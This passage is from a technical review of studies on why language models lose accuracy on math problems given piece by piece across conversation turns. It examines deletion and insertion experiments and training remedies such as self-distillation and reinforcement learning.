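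The two reasoning models also lost points on math, 18.5 for o3 and 28.2 for DeepSeek-R1. Over all six tasks, their losses were close to the average. Their replies were about a third longer than those of the other models. Laban and colleagues suggest that longer replies contain more assumptions, which the model may later confuse with what the user said. Two models are too few to say much about reasoning models in general.

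### Evidence that the early answer does the damage

In one math conversation in the preprint, the user wanted the total calories in some pastries. Llama-3.1-8B's first reply made up four pastries unrelated to the problem. As the user supplied the real facts, the model updated its calculations for the invented pastries too. Its final answer gave the calories for the mini blueberry muffins alone instead of the total, and was about half of the correct 85,000.

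To look for this pattern on a larger scale, Laban and colleagues grouped the code and math conversations by when the model first attempted an answer. The average score was 30.9% when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4% when it came in the last fifth. They take this as evidence that premature answers lower accuracy.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because a right answer ends the conversation. If the researchers measured timing against the number of turns that took place, every conversation with a right first attempt would fall into the last group, and every conversation in the first group would have begun with a wrong attempt. The 30.9% would then be the share of first-group conversations in which the model recovered from an early mistake. That rate is low, but it doesn't show how the same model would have done if it had waited.

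Comparing runs by reply length is fairer, because the researchers ranked each model's ten runs on each problem against one another. In math, the runs with the shortest replies scored 62.9% and those with the longest scored 56.1%. This fits the idea that models make more assumptions when they write more, although they may also write more when a conversation is already going badly.

The best evidence comes from recaps. In one condition, after giving the last piece of the problem, the user told the model that its earlier solutions were wrong, repeated all the facts in a single message and asked it to try again. The model then had all the facts in one place and good reason to drop its old answer. The table shows averages across math, code, database queries and calls to software tools.

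| Condition | GPT-4o (%) | GPT-4o-mini (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces joined in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece per turn | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One piece per turn, then a full recap | 76.6 | 66.5 |
| All earlier pieces repeated at every turn | 65.3 | 61.8 |

The recap recovered around half of the loss. GPT-4o still scored 14 points lower than when it received the joined pieces in a fresh conversation, and GPT-4o-mini scored 18 points lower, even though both had made extra attempts. Scattered facts can't explain the rest, so something else in the history must be causing it. The model's own early answers are the obvious candidate, and *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* found that deleting them helps. Some of the remaining loss could also come from the more general interference that appears after unrelated exchanges.

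Forgetting the first message seems an unlikely cause in short conversations. In a summarizing task where each turn added new documents, 48% of the citations in second-turn summaries were to documents from the first turn and 49% were to documents from the second. Models neglected the middle turns only in longer conversations.

The researchers added a sentence to GPT-4o's instructions saying that the user might not give all the information at once and that the model could ask for clarification. Its math score when it received the problem one piece per turn rose only from 67.9% to 68.7%.

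### Newer models

Laban's team repeated the test in 2026 on models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the average loss over the six tasks fell from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming. The article gives no separate figure for math. The improvement may be only half as large as it seems, because the original 39% was measured against the undivided problem, while the new baseline, as the article describes it, was the pieces of the problem joined in a single message. Measured against the joined pieces, the original loss would be about 36%.

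Another group, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), ran the same sharded math problems five times each on two newer models and on GPT-4o-mini in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. The last column shows scores with their proposed remedy, in which a separate model rewrites the conversation as a single request.

| Model | All at once (%) | One piece per turn (%) | With rewriting (%) |
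|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2 | 64.9 | 77.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.5 | 69.6 | 80.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.0 | 78.8 | 86.3 |

GPT-5.2 lost 25 points, about as many as GPT-4o did in the original experiment. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking lost 15, a real improvement on DeepSeek-R1's 28 if the two experiments are comparable. They differ in that Liu and colleagues arranged the pieces in a logical order. In the original, the simulated user chose each piece to suit the conversation, although Liu and colleagues believed the order was random. GPT-4o-mini lost 22 points in their version and 29 in the original, so the order may matter somewhat.

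These math results also show the rise in unreliability. GPT-5.2's five runs were either all right or all wrong on 89.4% of the problems when it received each problem at once, but on only 48.6% when it received one piece per turn.

*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* reports an average loss of 36 points across eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. This suggests that newer models have the same weakness.

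### The intent-mismatch account

Liu and colleagues argue that the errors arise because the model misinterprets what the user means, not because it is simply unreliable. They consider an early guess a sensible response to an incomplete question, because developers train chat models to be helpful and often penalize evasive replies. When the user then adds a fact without objecting to the model's last answer, the model may treat the lack of objection as agreement and build on the assumptions in that answer.

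They express this by splitting the model's performance into two parts. Let *C* be the conversation so far, *I* a possible intention of the user, and *R* the response. Then

*P*(*R* | *C*) = Σ *P*(*R* | *I*) · *P*(*I* | *C*),

where the sum runs over all possible intentions. *P*(*R* | *I*) describes how well the model does a task once it knows what the task is, and *P*(*I* | *C*) how well it infers the task from the conversation. Liu and colleagues hold that *P*(*R* | *I*) stays about the same in a conversation while *P*(*I* | *C*) gets worse. A vague message fits many intentions, so the model falls back on what an average user would want. They conclude that larger models can't solve the problem, because the missing information isn't in the text.

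That argument works for the baker problem before the user gives the tray size, because no model can know that a tray holds 8 rolls if nobody has said so. But it doesn't work for the last turn, when all the facts are in the conversation. The models scored 86% on average when they read the same pieces in one message, so the pieces leave little doubt about what the user wants.

The models in the original experiment lost between 34% and almost 50% of their performance. Liu and colleagues cite a constant "degradation" of about 60% across these models as evidence that model size doesn't matter, but 60% is roughly the share of performance that the models kept. The range of losses and the difference between GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking on math both suggest that some models handle late facts better than others.

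Their remedy recovered between 44% and 57% of the loss on math. A model they call the mediator reads the whole conversation and writes a single complete request, which the tested model answers without seeing the conversation. Another model wrote a short list of rules for the mediator after comparing failed conversations with successful single-message versions of the same problems, five for each task. The researchers left those problems out of the test.

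Two other methods worked much less well on GPT-4o-mini. A tool that stores facts from the conversation and retrieves them when needed raised its math score from 64.9% to 66.9%, and a plain summary lowered it to 62.0%. Liu and colleagues reasonably conclude that the model hadn't just forgotten the facts. A summary may also have preserved the model's wrong assumptions along with what the user said.

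Early commitment would also explain the gain from the mediator, so the gain doesn't show that misread intentions are the cause. With the mediator, the tested model no longer sees its own early answer, so it can't stick to it. The mediator is even instructed to take numbers only from the user and ignore the AI's replies. In the baker example, this would remove the assumed 10 rolls per tray and the answer of 50. The experiment also used only one kind of simulated user, so it can't test the claim that models fail to adapt to how individual people express themselves.

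The two accounts mostly describe the same failure, in which a model guesses a missing fact and keeps relying on the guess. Liu and colleagues add a possible reason, which is that the model takes the user's silence as approval. This could explain why a model keeps an assumption that the user never mentions, such as a few burnt rolls that it subtracted unprompted. It is less convincing for the tray size, since a user who says that each tray holds 8 has directly contradicted the model's guess of 10.

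In the recap condition, the user rejected the old answers and stated the complete problem, but GPT-4o still scored 14 points lower than it did on the joined pieces. Misreading the user's silence may therefore explain part of the loss, but an early answer seems to do harm even after the user has made the request clear.

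## Experiments that remove or change the earlier exchange

To test whether an early guess lowers the model's final score, an experimenter can keep the final question fixed, change one part of the history and have the model answer again. Comparing different conversations can't show this, because the ones in which the model guesses early may contain harder problems.

An experimenter can delete the model's first reply, so that the second is sampled from π(r₂ | q₁, q₂) instead of π(r₂ | q₁, r₁, q₂). The experimenter can also replace the first reply with a different one, r₁′, so that the second is sampled from π(r₂ | q₁, r₁′, q₂). Everything else stays the same, so any reliable difference in accuracy comes from the change to the first reply. In the baker problem with the missing tray size, the experimenter would delete the reply that assumed 10 rolls to a tray, keep both user messages, and count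 how often the model then answers 26.

If deleting text from the earlier exchange raises accuracy, something about that text was causing errors. An insertion that lowers accuracy shows that the inserted text can cause errors, though it may not be the usual cause in ordinary conversations.

### Removing the model's replies

Jenny Huang and colleagues used this method in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* to test GPT-5.2 and three smaller open models on the 103 sharded GSM8K problems from Laban's team. They replaced each of the model's earlier replies with a short placeholder and scored the answer it gave after receiving the last fact. With the full history, scores were similar to those Laban's team had reported. Removing the replies restored part of the lost accuracy.

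Two details of the setup may have affected the size of the recovery. The placeholders came with an instruction to focus only on the user's most recent message. In a sharded problem, that message contains a single fact, so the instruction may have reduced the recovery. Qwen3-4B also had to fit its reasoning and answer into 1,024 tokens, so some of its errors may be unfinished answers.

In one of the conversations where removing the model's replies corrected its final answer, John sells planks from an 80-foot tree. He can use 80% of it, cuts that part into 4-foot logs, makes 5 planks from each log and sells each plank for $1.20. That gives 64 feet, 16 logs, 80 planks and $96. When Qwen3-4B had read only the height, it assumed that the tree was a cylinder 10 inches across and calculated its volume as 44.2 cubic feet instead of 43.6. It used that figure in its later replies and ended with $97.80.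 If it had calculated the volume correctly, the assumed diameter would have cancelled out, because the usable volume divided by the volume of one log is still 16.

GPT-5.2 made a different mistake on a problem about how much tea a party started with. The user first said that four students drank 1.5 quarts each and that 10 quarts remained, and the model answered 4 gallons (16 quarts). The user then added that 16 students drank 2 quarts each. The model replaced the first group with the second and answered 10.5 gallons. With its earlier replies removed, it counted both groups and gave the correct answer, 12 gallons.

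In a third problem, two pools leak at the same rate. Qwen3-4B wrote in an early reply that the ratio between the amounts of water in them would therefore stay constant, although equal leaks preserve the difference, not the ratio. When the user's next fact contradicted this, the model answered that the problem was impossible. It found the right answer, 8 gallons, when the early reply was removed. All three cases come from conversations where removal helped, so they don't show how common each mistake is.

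Separately from his 100-turn conversations, Şenol ran a paired version of the test on 48 sharded problems of four to nine pieces each. Each model answered every problem once with its own replies in the history and once with only the user's messages. He decided how to analyze the results before collecting any data.

| Model | Replies kept (%) | Replies removed (%) | Problems solved only with replies removed | Problems solved only with replies kept | Adjusted p-value |
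|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.8 | 89.6 | 12 | 2 | 0.026 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 85.4 | 95.8 | 6 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Mistral-7B | 6.3 | 35.4 | 16 | 2 | 0.004 |

The significance test uses only the problems whose result changed between the two conditions. It gives the probability that a fair coin would split them at least as unevenly, and the last column also adjusts for testing three models. For Llama-4 Scout, seven problems changed, six of them in favour of removal. The chance of a split at least that uneven in either direction is 2 × (1 + 7)/2⁷, or 12.5%, so the result is compatible with no effect. But the 95% interval for the loss runs from 0 to 21 points, so the loss could also be as large as GPT-4o-mini's.

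Each reply had to end with either an answer or a notice that the model needed more information. With its own replies in the history, Mistral-7B tended to keep giving the notice even after it had received the last fact, which is the opposite of committing to an answer too early. The model seems to have repeated the form of its earlier replies, which had been appropriate when facts were still missing.

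*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) reports a test in which the model regenerates only the last reply of a recorded conversation, which is the same in every condition before the researchers change the history. GPT-5-mini solved 60% of the math problems with the full history, 85% without its earlier replies, and 80% when the researchers joined the user's messages into one. They had chosen problems that the model often failed with the full history, so these conversations probably contain more damaging replies than usual. The scores are all multiples of 5%, which suggests there were only about 20 problems.

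Removing the earlier exchange also raised newer models' scores. Averaged over math, code, database queries and software tool calls, GPT-5.4's score rose from 60.4% to 74.5%, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 51.3% to 69.5%, and Kimi K2.6's from 60.4% to 68.2%. The researchers had selected these problems for difficulty too.

### Separating the content of the replies from their length

Deleting replies also shortens the text and moves the user's messages closer together. Şenol therefore describes his result as the net effect of keeping the replies and doesn't attribute it to their content alone.

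One way to test whether the length of the earlier exchange matters is to replace the replies with unrelated text of the same length. Jenny Huang and colleagues did this with GPT-5.2 on real conversations about many subjects. Another language model had flagged 96 responses as carrying over something harmful from an earlier reply, such as a false fact, faulty code or a misreading of the request. When the researchers replaced the earlier replies with random Wikipedia passages or code, the same check flagged none of the new responses. But this result was almost guaranteed, because a model can't repeat an invented fact that is no longer in the history. A better test would compare accuracy on math problems with real replies and with filler.

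Another remedy is to remove one short passage at a time, which leaves the length and order of the messages almost unchanged. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* tested 111 passages from the replies in 30 sharded conversations by regenerating the last reply many times with each passage and many times without it.

Removing a passage raised accuracy by only 2 points on average, but the effects varied more than chance would explain. Removing a passage changed accuracy by at least 25 points, up or down, in sixteen cases, where chance alone would produce about nine. Most passages therefore seem to have made little difference, while a few helped or hurt a lot. To check the method, the researchers also planted passages. Removing a planted falsehood raised accuracy by 36.8 points, and removing a planted passage that contained the correct solution lowered it by 44.7.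 That solution was a database query, so the result may not carry over exactly to math.

The same paper contains evidence that the earlier replies can mislead a second model that only reviews the conversation. This reviewer wrote a statement of the task and an assessment of the work so far, which the researchers added to the conversation before GPT-5-mini answered. GPT-5-mini solved 60% of the math problems with no review, 80% when the reviewer wrote the task statement from the user's messages alone, and 40% when the reviewer could also see the earlier replies. Telling the reviewer to rely only on what the user had said did not close the gap between 40% and 80%. These scores come from single runs on the same small set of problems, and in related math tests nearly half of the reviews contained the answer, so some of the 80% may come from the reviewer solving the problem itself.

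### When removal does harm

Deleting earlier text can remove correct work as well as mistakes. Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AhaPro* with rebus puzzles, in which pictures and the arrangement of letters stand for a word or phrase. They stopped each model after it had proposed an answer and then identified evidence against it. The model then continued with either its reasoning so far or only the picture, the task and a standard note of the evidence and the conflict.

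The models were much less likely to keep a wrong answer when their reasoning was removed from the conversation. Qwen 3.7 Plus kept 34 of 60 wrong answers with its reasoning in the conversation and 15 without it. For Qwen 3.8 Max, the number fell from 21 of 44 to 4. But the models usually replaced the wrong answer with another wrong one, and they also lost more of their right answers.

| Model | Wrong answers corrected, reasoning kept | Wrong answers corrected, reasoning removed | Right answers lost, reasoning kept | Right answers lost, reasoning removed |
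|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 6 of 60 | 11 of 60 | 1 of 22 | 4 of 22 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 5 of 44 | 7 of 44 | 4 of 31 | 9 of 31 |

Across both models, removing the text led to seven more wrong answers being corrected and eight more right answers being lost, so the total number of right answers barely changed. The samples are too small to establish either effect, and Guo and colleagues describe these tests as exploratory. The deleted text was also the model's reasoning within a single answer, not a reply from an earlier turn. Still, the result is a reason to count the right answers that removal loses as well as the wrong answers it corrects.

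Sharded math is unusually well suited to removing the model's earlier turns because the user's messages contain every fact the model needs. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* reports a customer-service test in which the results of diagnostic checks appeared only in the model's own turns. Every model scored 0% when those turns were removed, while three of the models scored between 68% and 79% with the full history. A follow-up question about the baker falls between these cases. The model can work out the 26 rolls again from the user's first message, but it could make a mistake when it does.

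### Adding a change that the user rejects or accepts

Insertion experiments add one exchange to an existing conversation. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* introduces a benchmark for this called Intent-Eval. Its 414 tasks are adapted from the sharded tasks of Laban's team. They include 103 math problems, and the rest involve writing code, querying databases and calling software tools.

In one math problem, a chef buys 4 bags of onions. Each bag weighs 50 pounds and each pound costs $1.50, so the chef spends $300. After the user has given the number of bags, the conversation can continue in four ways:

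- The user gives the remaining facts.
- The user first asks two clarifying questions, such as how the number of bags enters the calculation.
- The user suggests 2 bags, then rejects the idea.
- The user suggests 2 bags, then accepts the idea, which changes the right answer to $150.

The model replies to each added message before the user moves on to the remaining facts. The clarifying questions are a control because they add as many turns as a suggestion and a decision do but change nothing. Only the final answer counts, whereas in the original sharding experiment a model also got credit for an earlier answer that happened to be right.

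The clarifying questions lowered accuracy by 4.43 points compared with the plain sharded conversation, across eight models and all four kinds of task. The losses mentioned earlier were 5.55 points after an accepted change and 8.06 after a rejected one, so more than half of each loss could come from simply having two extra exchanges, regardless of their content.

The math scores follow a different pattern.

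| Model | Whole problem in one message (%) | One piece per turn (%) | With clarifying questions (%) | With a rejected change (%) | With an accepted change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95.1 | 76.7 | 73.8 | 62.1 | 64.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.1 | 65.0 | 68.0 | 65.0 | 68.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98.1 | 56.3 | 57.3 | 54.4 | 54.4 |
| 3.7-Flash | 97.1 | 72.8 | 67.0 | 68.0 | 61.2 |
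| Qwen3.6-27B | 98.1 | 73.8 | 71.8 | 61.2 | 67.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 97.1 | 69.9 | 65.0 | 58.3 | 66.0 |
| Average of 8 models | 93.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 | 53.0 | 57.3 |

The average includes two older 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The paper identifies 3.7-Flash only by that name and a logo.

The clarifying questions lowered math scores by about 2 points on average, and three of the eight models showed no drop. The loss across all tasks was 4.43 points, but more than half of it came from the coding scores of three models, which fell by 22 to 31 points each. The overall figure therefore overstates how much a harmless question lowers math scores.

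A rejected change lowered math scores by 11 points, 9 more than the clarifying questions did. The extra turns can't explain that difference, so it probably comes from the rejected number. The effect varied a great deal between models. GPT-5.6 Luna scored almost 15 points lower than in the plain sharded conversation, while Claude Sonnet 5 scored the same in both. One problem is worth about 1 point, so differences of 2 or 3 points between columns could easily be chance.

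A rejected change may do more harm than an accepted one because a model that uses the most recent number will be right after an acceptance but wrong after a rejection. The model may also have recalculated with 2 bags when the user suggested it, which would leave a worked solution with the wrong number in the conversation. The experiment didn't test either explanation.

These scores come from fairly short replies. The researchers used the default sampling settings for the commercial models and don't report the reasoning effort. They limited replies, including reasoning, to 1,000 tokens when the problem came in one message and 4,096 in the conversations. A model that solves 95% of the problems within 1,000 tokens is unlikely to fall to 65% because of a 4,096-token limit. But the results don't show how the models would do if they reasoned for much longer.

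### The same change in a single message

Models lose accuracy when a number in a problem is replaced, even if the problem and the replacement come in a single message. The researchers also used a single message to test a rejected number. It stated the whole problem, then ended with the suggested number and the decision to reject it. They also tested the changed problem by itself, in case it was harder with 2 bags than with 4.

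| Model | Original problem (%) | Original problem with a rejected change (%) | Changed problem (%) | Original problem with an accepted change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95.1 | 84.5 | 96.1 | 90.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.1 | 89.3 | 92.2 | 87.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98.1 | 93.2 | 97.1 | 94.2 |
| 3.7-Flash | 97.1 | 95.1 | 99.0 | 92.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 98.1 | 93.2 | 97.1 | 87.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 97.1 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 87.4 |
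| Average of 8 models | 93.6 | 85.0 | 92.8 | 84.6 |

The changed problems were hardly any harder when stated directly. A rejected change in the message also lowered every model's accuracy, by 8.6 points on average. Spreading the same content over several turns increased the loss from 9% of the models' original score in a single message to 17% in the sharded conversation.

### Rejected numbers in wrong answers

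If models mistake a rejected number for one that still applies, that number should appear in their wrong answers. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* reports how often this happened on problems that a model solved in the plain sharded conversation but missed after a rejected change. Across ten models, 67.70% of these wrong math responses contained the rejected content. After an accepted change, 47.94% of the new wrong responses contained the content that the change had replaced.

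Some of these responses clearly used the wrong number. In one problem, Jairus earns $0.80 per task and Jenny earns $0.50, and each completes 20 tasks, so Jairus earns $6 more. The user suggested $0.90 for Jairus and then rejected it, but GPT-5.6 Luna used $0.90 and answered $8. Claude Sonnet 5 made the opposite error in a problem about a $2,400 paycheck, half of which goes into retirement savings. The user raised the share of the paycheck spent on a car payment from 20% to 21%, but the model still used 20% and answered that $720 was left instead of $696.

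The 67.70% figure probably overstates how often this happened. The automatic check searched the whole response, including the explanation, for the rejected number or the answer that number would have produced. It would therefore count a response that mentioned the number only to set it aside, or one where a small number such as 2 appeared for another reason. The researchers don't report how often the rejected content appeared in correct responses, which would show how much of the 67.70% comes from such matches.

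Repeated changes of mind lower accuracy further. In a test on all four kinds of task, four smaller models averaged 47.6% in the plain sharded conversation. Their average fell to 32.2% after one rejected suggestion, 27.1% after two and 26.8% after four. Adding the same number of clarifying questions instead lowered it to 39.5%. After one rejected suggestion, four more pairs of clarifying questions lowered accuracy by another 2.7 points.

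### Adding mistakes to the history

The finding that models make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones also comes from an insertion experiment. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* isolates the effect with a task requiring almost no reasoning. The model has a list that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the user names a word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total.

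To prevent earlier mistakes from making later updates count as wrong, the researchers scored an update as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. For example, if the history gives a total of 36 instead of the correct 26, and the next word is worth 5, then 41 counts as correct.

The researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones so they could vary the share of mistakes in the history. Even with no mistakes, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, so a long conversation by itself lowers accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further when the researchers added mistakes. They think this happens because models learn in training to predict the text most likely to follow what they have read, and a series of wrong totals makes another wrong total more likely.

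This is stronger evidence than comparing conversations that happened to contain more or fewer mistakes, because the researchers set the error rate themselves. They measured the effect after many turns, though, so the result doesn't show how much accuracy a model loses in the second turn, when it has only one earlier reply to imitate.

Models that reasoned before answering showed no such effect. The two Qwen3.5 models both reason at length, so imitation of errors is unlikely to explain their large losses after a wrong first answer.

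## Whether training on single questions causes the drop

Deleting a model's earlier replies often restores some of the lost accuracy, but this doesn't explain why models rely on those replies so heavily. One possible cause is that their math training rarely includes earlier turns. A typical training example is one complete problem with one complete solution, and reinforcement learning usually rewards a right final answer to such a problem. The model therefore gets plenty of practice answering standalone questions, π(r | q), but little practice answering a second question after an earlier exchange, π(r₂ | q₁, r₁, q₂), where it has to use some parts of the history and ignore others.

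Let *S* be accuracy when a problem comes in one message, and *M* accuracy when it comes in a later turn or over several turns. If single-question training causes the drop, more of it should widen the gap by raising *S* faster than *M*, and training on conversations should raise *M* more than *S*. A rise in *M* after conversation training would be weak evidence, because practice improves most skills and *M* has more room to improve. A gap that widens as single-question training continues would be much stronger evidence.

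### More practice at single answers

The evidence that training on single questions makes the drop larger is mixed. Math-tuned models lost more accuracy than general-purpose ones on MathChat's follow-ups, but the two groups also differ in many other ways. In the comparison of two training stages, reinforcement learning on math problems didn't seem to increase the drop after an unrelated exchange.

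A closer comparison is SCoRe, an earlier method for training self-correction that Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues introduced in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Gemini 1.5 Flash answered competition problems, then received a message saying that its solution might contain an error and asking it to correct any it found.

| Further training | First answer (%) | Second answer (%) | Change (points) |
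|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | −11.2 |
| Fine-tuning on successful corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | −14.2 |
| The same, plus right answers left unchanged | 53.6 | 54.0 | +0.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on first answers only | 61.8 | 59.4 | −2.4 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | +4.4 |

Reinforcement learning on first answers alone reduced the second-turn drop from 11.2 points to 2.4, whereas the hypothesis predicts that the drop would grow. The result comes from one model and one kind of second turn, but this training also produced most of the gain in second answers that SCoRe achieved.

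Plain fine-tuning did much worse. When the examples contained only wrong answers that the model had then corrected, it learned to change answers too readily, and the share of problems that went from right to wrong rose from 15.8% to 19.6%. Adding examples of right answers left unchanged made the model keep almost all its answers, and it corrected only 2.6% of problems. Kumar and colleagues also point out that the mistakes in a fixed set of training examples differ from those the model makes after training, so it can learn to correct the old mistakes without getting better at correcting its new ones.

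SCoRe trains on the model's current answers instead of fixed examples. It first rewards good second answers while keeping the first answers close to the original model's. It then rewards both answers, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one and a penalty for the reverse.

*A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses simpler feedback during reinforcement learning, a message such as "Let's try again" after each wrong answer. This improved multi-turn accuracy by up to 14% and preserved single-turn performance. But because the message follows only wrong answers, the model doesn't practice keeping a right one. The gain may not carry over to conversations where a user asks "Are you sure?" about a correct answer.

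### Learning from the model's own single-turn answers

Other researchers have trained models on sharded problems, guided by the same model's better performance on complete problems. In self-distillation, one copy of the model, the teacher, gets the whole problem in a single message. A second copy, the student, gets the same problem over several turns, with its own replies in between. The student then writes a final answer, and training moves its next-token probabilities closer to the teacher's at each token of that answer.

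*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* applies this to conversations in which the user may change the task, under the name Intent-OPSD. The teacher reads whichever version the user settled on. In the onion problem, that means 4 bags after a rejected change and 2 after an accepted one. If *p* is the teacher's distribution over the next token and *s* is the student's, the loss at that token is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

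½ Σ *p* log(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *s* log(*s*/*m*), with *m* = (*p* + *s*)/2,

where the sums run over all possible tokens. It is zero when the two distributions match. Only the student changes, and its earlier replies don't count towards the loss.

Accuracy rose by an average of 10.81 points across four models and four domains. In math alone, it rose by 7.7 points, from 46.7% to 54.4%. The table shows the math averages for the four models, along with results from ordinary fine-tuning on the same conversations with the teacher's correct solutions as targets.

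| Conversation | Before training (%) | Fine-tuning (%) | Self-distillation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One piece per turn | 54.4 | 57.8 | 66.0 |
| With clarifying questions | 51.7 | 52.9 | 61.7 |
| With an accepted change | 47.3 | 46.1 | 54.6 |
| With a rejected change | 33.5 | 36.2 | 35.2 |

Self-distillation barely helped after a rejected change, and Qwen3-8B's score in those conversations fell from 37.9% to 23.3%. So the training helped most when the model only had to combine facts and least when it had to disregard one. The paper doesn't report single-message accuracy after training, so we can't tell whether *M* rose more than *S*.

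In *Found in Conversation*, Tianlang Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) report accuracy on both undivided problems and sharded ones, which are given one piece per turn. They first fine-tuned five models on sharded GSM8K problems, with replies that put off answering until the last fact arrived, then used self-distillation on the final answer. Sharded accuracy rose by 20 to 27 points, while undivided accuracy changed by between −4.2 and +1.5 points. For Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning alone raised sharded accuracy from 44.7% to 55.6%, and self-distillation then raised it to 71.7%.

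Some of that gain has little to do with early guesses. Before this training, Llama-3.1-8B hadn't attempted an answer in 22.2% of its conversations, even after receiving every fact. Training cut this to 3.3%. If all of the extra attempts were right, they would explain at most 19 of the 27 points Llama gained. For Qwen2.5-7B, extra attempts could explain at most 4 of the 20 points gained.

Telling a model to wait until the user had given every necessary value was no substitute for training. This instruction lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score to 31.3%, though it raised Phi-4's from 61.2% to 67.9%.

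*MAIGO* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also trains the replies before the last one. For these, the teacher reads the user's messages so far with the model's own replies deleted. For the final answer, the teacher also gets the complete problem. On the full GSM8K test set, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's sharded score from 70.5% to 82.5% and its score on undivided problems from 89.1% to 90.3%.

### Rewarding answers in later turns

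Reinforcement learning can use the same comparison between complete and sharded problems. Xingwu Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, trained four small models with a method called RLSTA. They kept only conversations in which the model did worse than it did on the complete problem. For each of these, the model wrote eight final answers, and training made the ones with above-average rewards more likely. The reward for an answer *y* of *n* tokens was

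*R* = *V* + (1/8) [∏ π₀(*yₜ* | complete problem, *y₁*, …, *yₜ₋₁*)]^(1/*n*),

where *V* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and π₀ is the original model. The bracketed term is higher for answers that the original model would be likely to write if it had the complete problem. It can add at most 1/8, so a right answer always earns more than a wrong one.

Accuracy on sharded math problems rose by 13 to 22 points, while single-message accuracy changed by between −0.8 and +2.1 points. Rewarding only right answers on the same kind of conversation gave gains of 7 to 17 points, so most of the improvement didn't require comparing with the complete problem. The gain may depend on the setup, since RLSTA raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 22 points in the original experiment but by only 6.5 when Zheng and colleagues retested it with 100 training steps and a different simulated user.

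This study has the clearest test on conversations unlike those in training. The models were trained on conversations in which the user gave facts one at a time, and on others in which the user gave a complete but faulty problem and then corrected it. In one new test, the user gave wrong facts one by one and then corrected them all. Training raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on this test from 56.8% to 79.4%. When the user corrected each fact straight away, training raised it only from 54.2% to 60.0%.

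### Rewarding the model for waiting

In *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, Ming Li, Pei Chen and colleagues (2025) reward a model for declining to answer while facts are missing. In 10% of the training conversations, the user stops before giving the whole problem, and the model earns its reward by writing "Abstain". In the rest, it earns the reward by giving the right final answer. Training starts with complete problems, moves to problems split into two pieces, and adds another piece whenever the average reward reaches 80% of its level on complete problems.

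Qwen3-8B's score on math problems split across several turns rose from 72.8% to 82.2%, while its score with the pieces joined in one message fell from 88.4% to 87.2%. Fine-tuning on Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies raised the score on the split problems only to 75.6%.

The researchers also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, in conversations without the reward for waiting, so that only answers earned a reward. Across math, code, database queries and tool calls, its accuracy on sharded problems rose from 58.8% to 64.3% of its accuracy on the joined pieces. When training included the reward for waiting, this share reached 71.9%. Without that reward, the model declined to answer only 17.4% of incomplete problems, down from 23.0% before training. The drop may therefore come partly from what training rewards, and not just from how many turns it contains.

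Rewarding a model too much for waiting is harmful. When half of the training conversations were incomplete, the model declined to answer 92.8% of incomplete problems, but its accuracy on sharded problems fell to 27.4% of its accuracy when the pieces were joined. Encouraging a model to ask more clarifying questions isn't a reliable remedy either. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (Zeng, Das and colleagues, 2026) found that this lowered the model's scores in math, coding and writing.

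### The same model under five methods

All five methods for sharded problems have results for Qwen2.5-7B, so their math scores can be compared. Their starting scores differ because the problem sets, simulated users and scoring differ, so the change from each starting score is more informative than the final score.

| Method | Sharded, before (%) | Sharded, after (%) | Change (points) | Change in one message (points) |
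|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Found in Conversation* | 58.9 | 78.7 | +19.8 | −0.6 |
| *MAIGO* | 70.5 | 82.5 | +12.0 | +1.2 |
| RLSTA | 63.8 | 85.7 | +21.9 | −0.8 to +2.1 across models |
| Reward for waiting | 59.8 | 79.2 | +19.4 | +1.2, with joined pieces |
| Intent-OPSD | 49.5 | 62.1 | +12.6 | Not reported |

In the four studies that report both, *M* rose far more than *S*, as the hypothesis predicts. The evidence that these gains carry over to other kinds of conversation is weaker. Tianlang Chen and colleagues had a simulated user state false values and correct them later, and their trained Llama-3.1-8B scored 69.5%, close to its 71.0% on the same 20 problems with an ordinary user. They didn't run the untrained model on this test, so we don't know how much the training contributed. Intent-OPSD kept its average advantage over the untrained models when the user added up to four more exchanges,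 but after four rejected changes, ordinary fine-tuning scored slightly higher (38.6% against 35.2%, across all domains).

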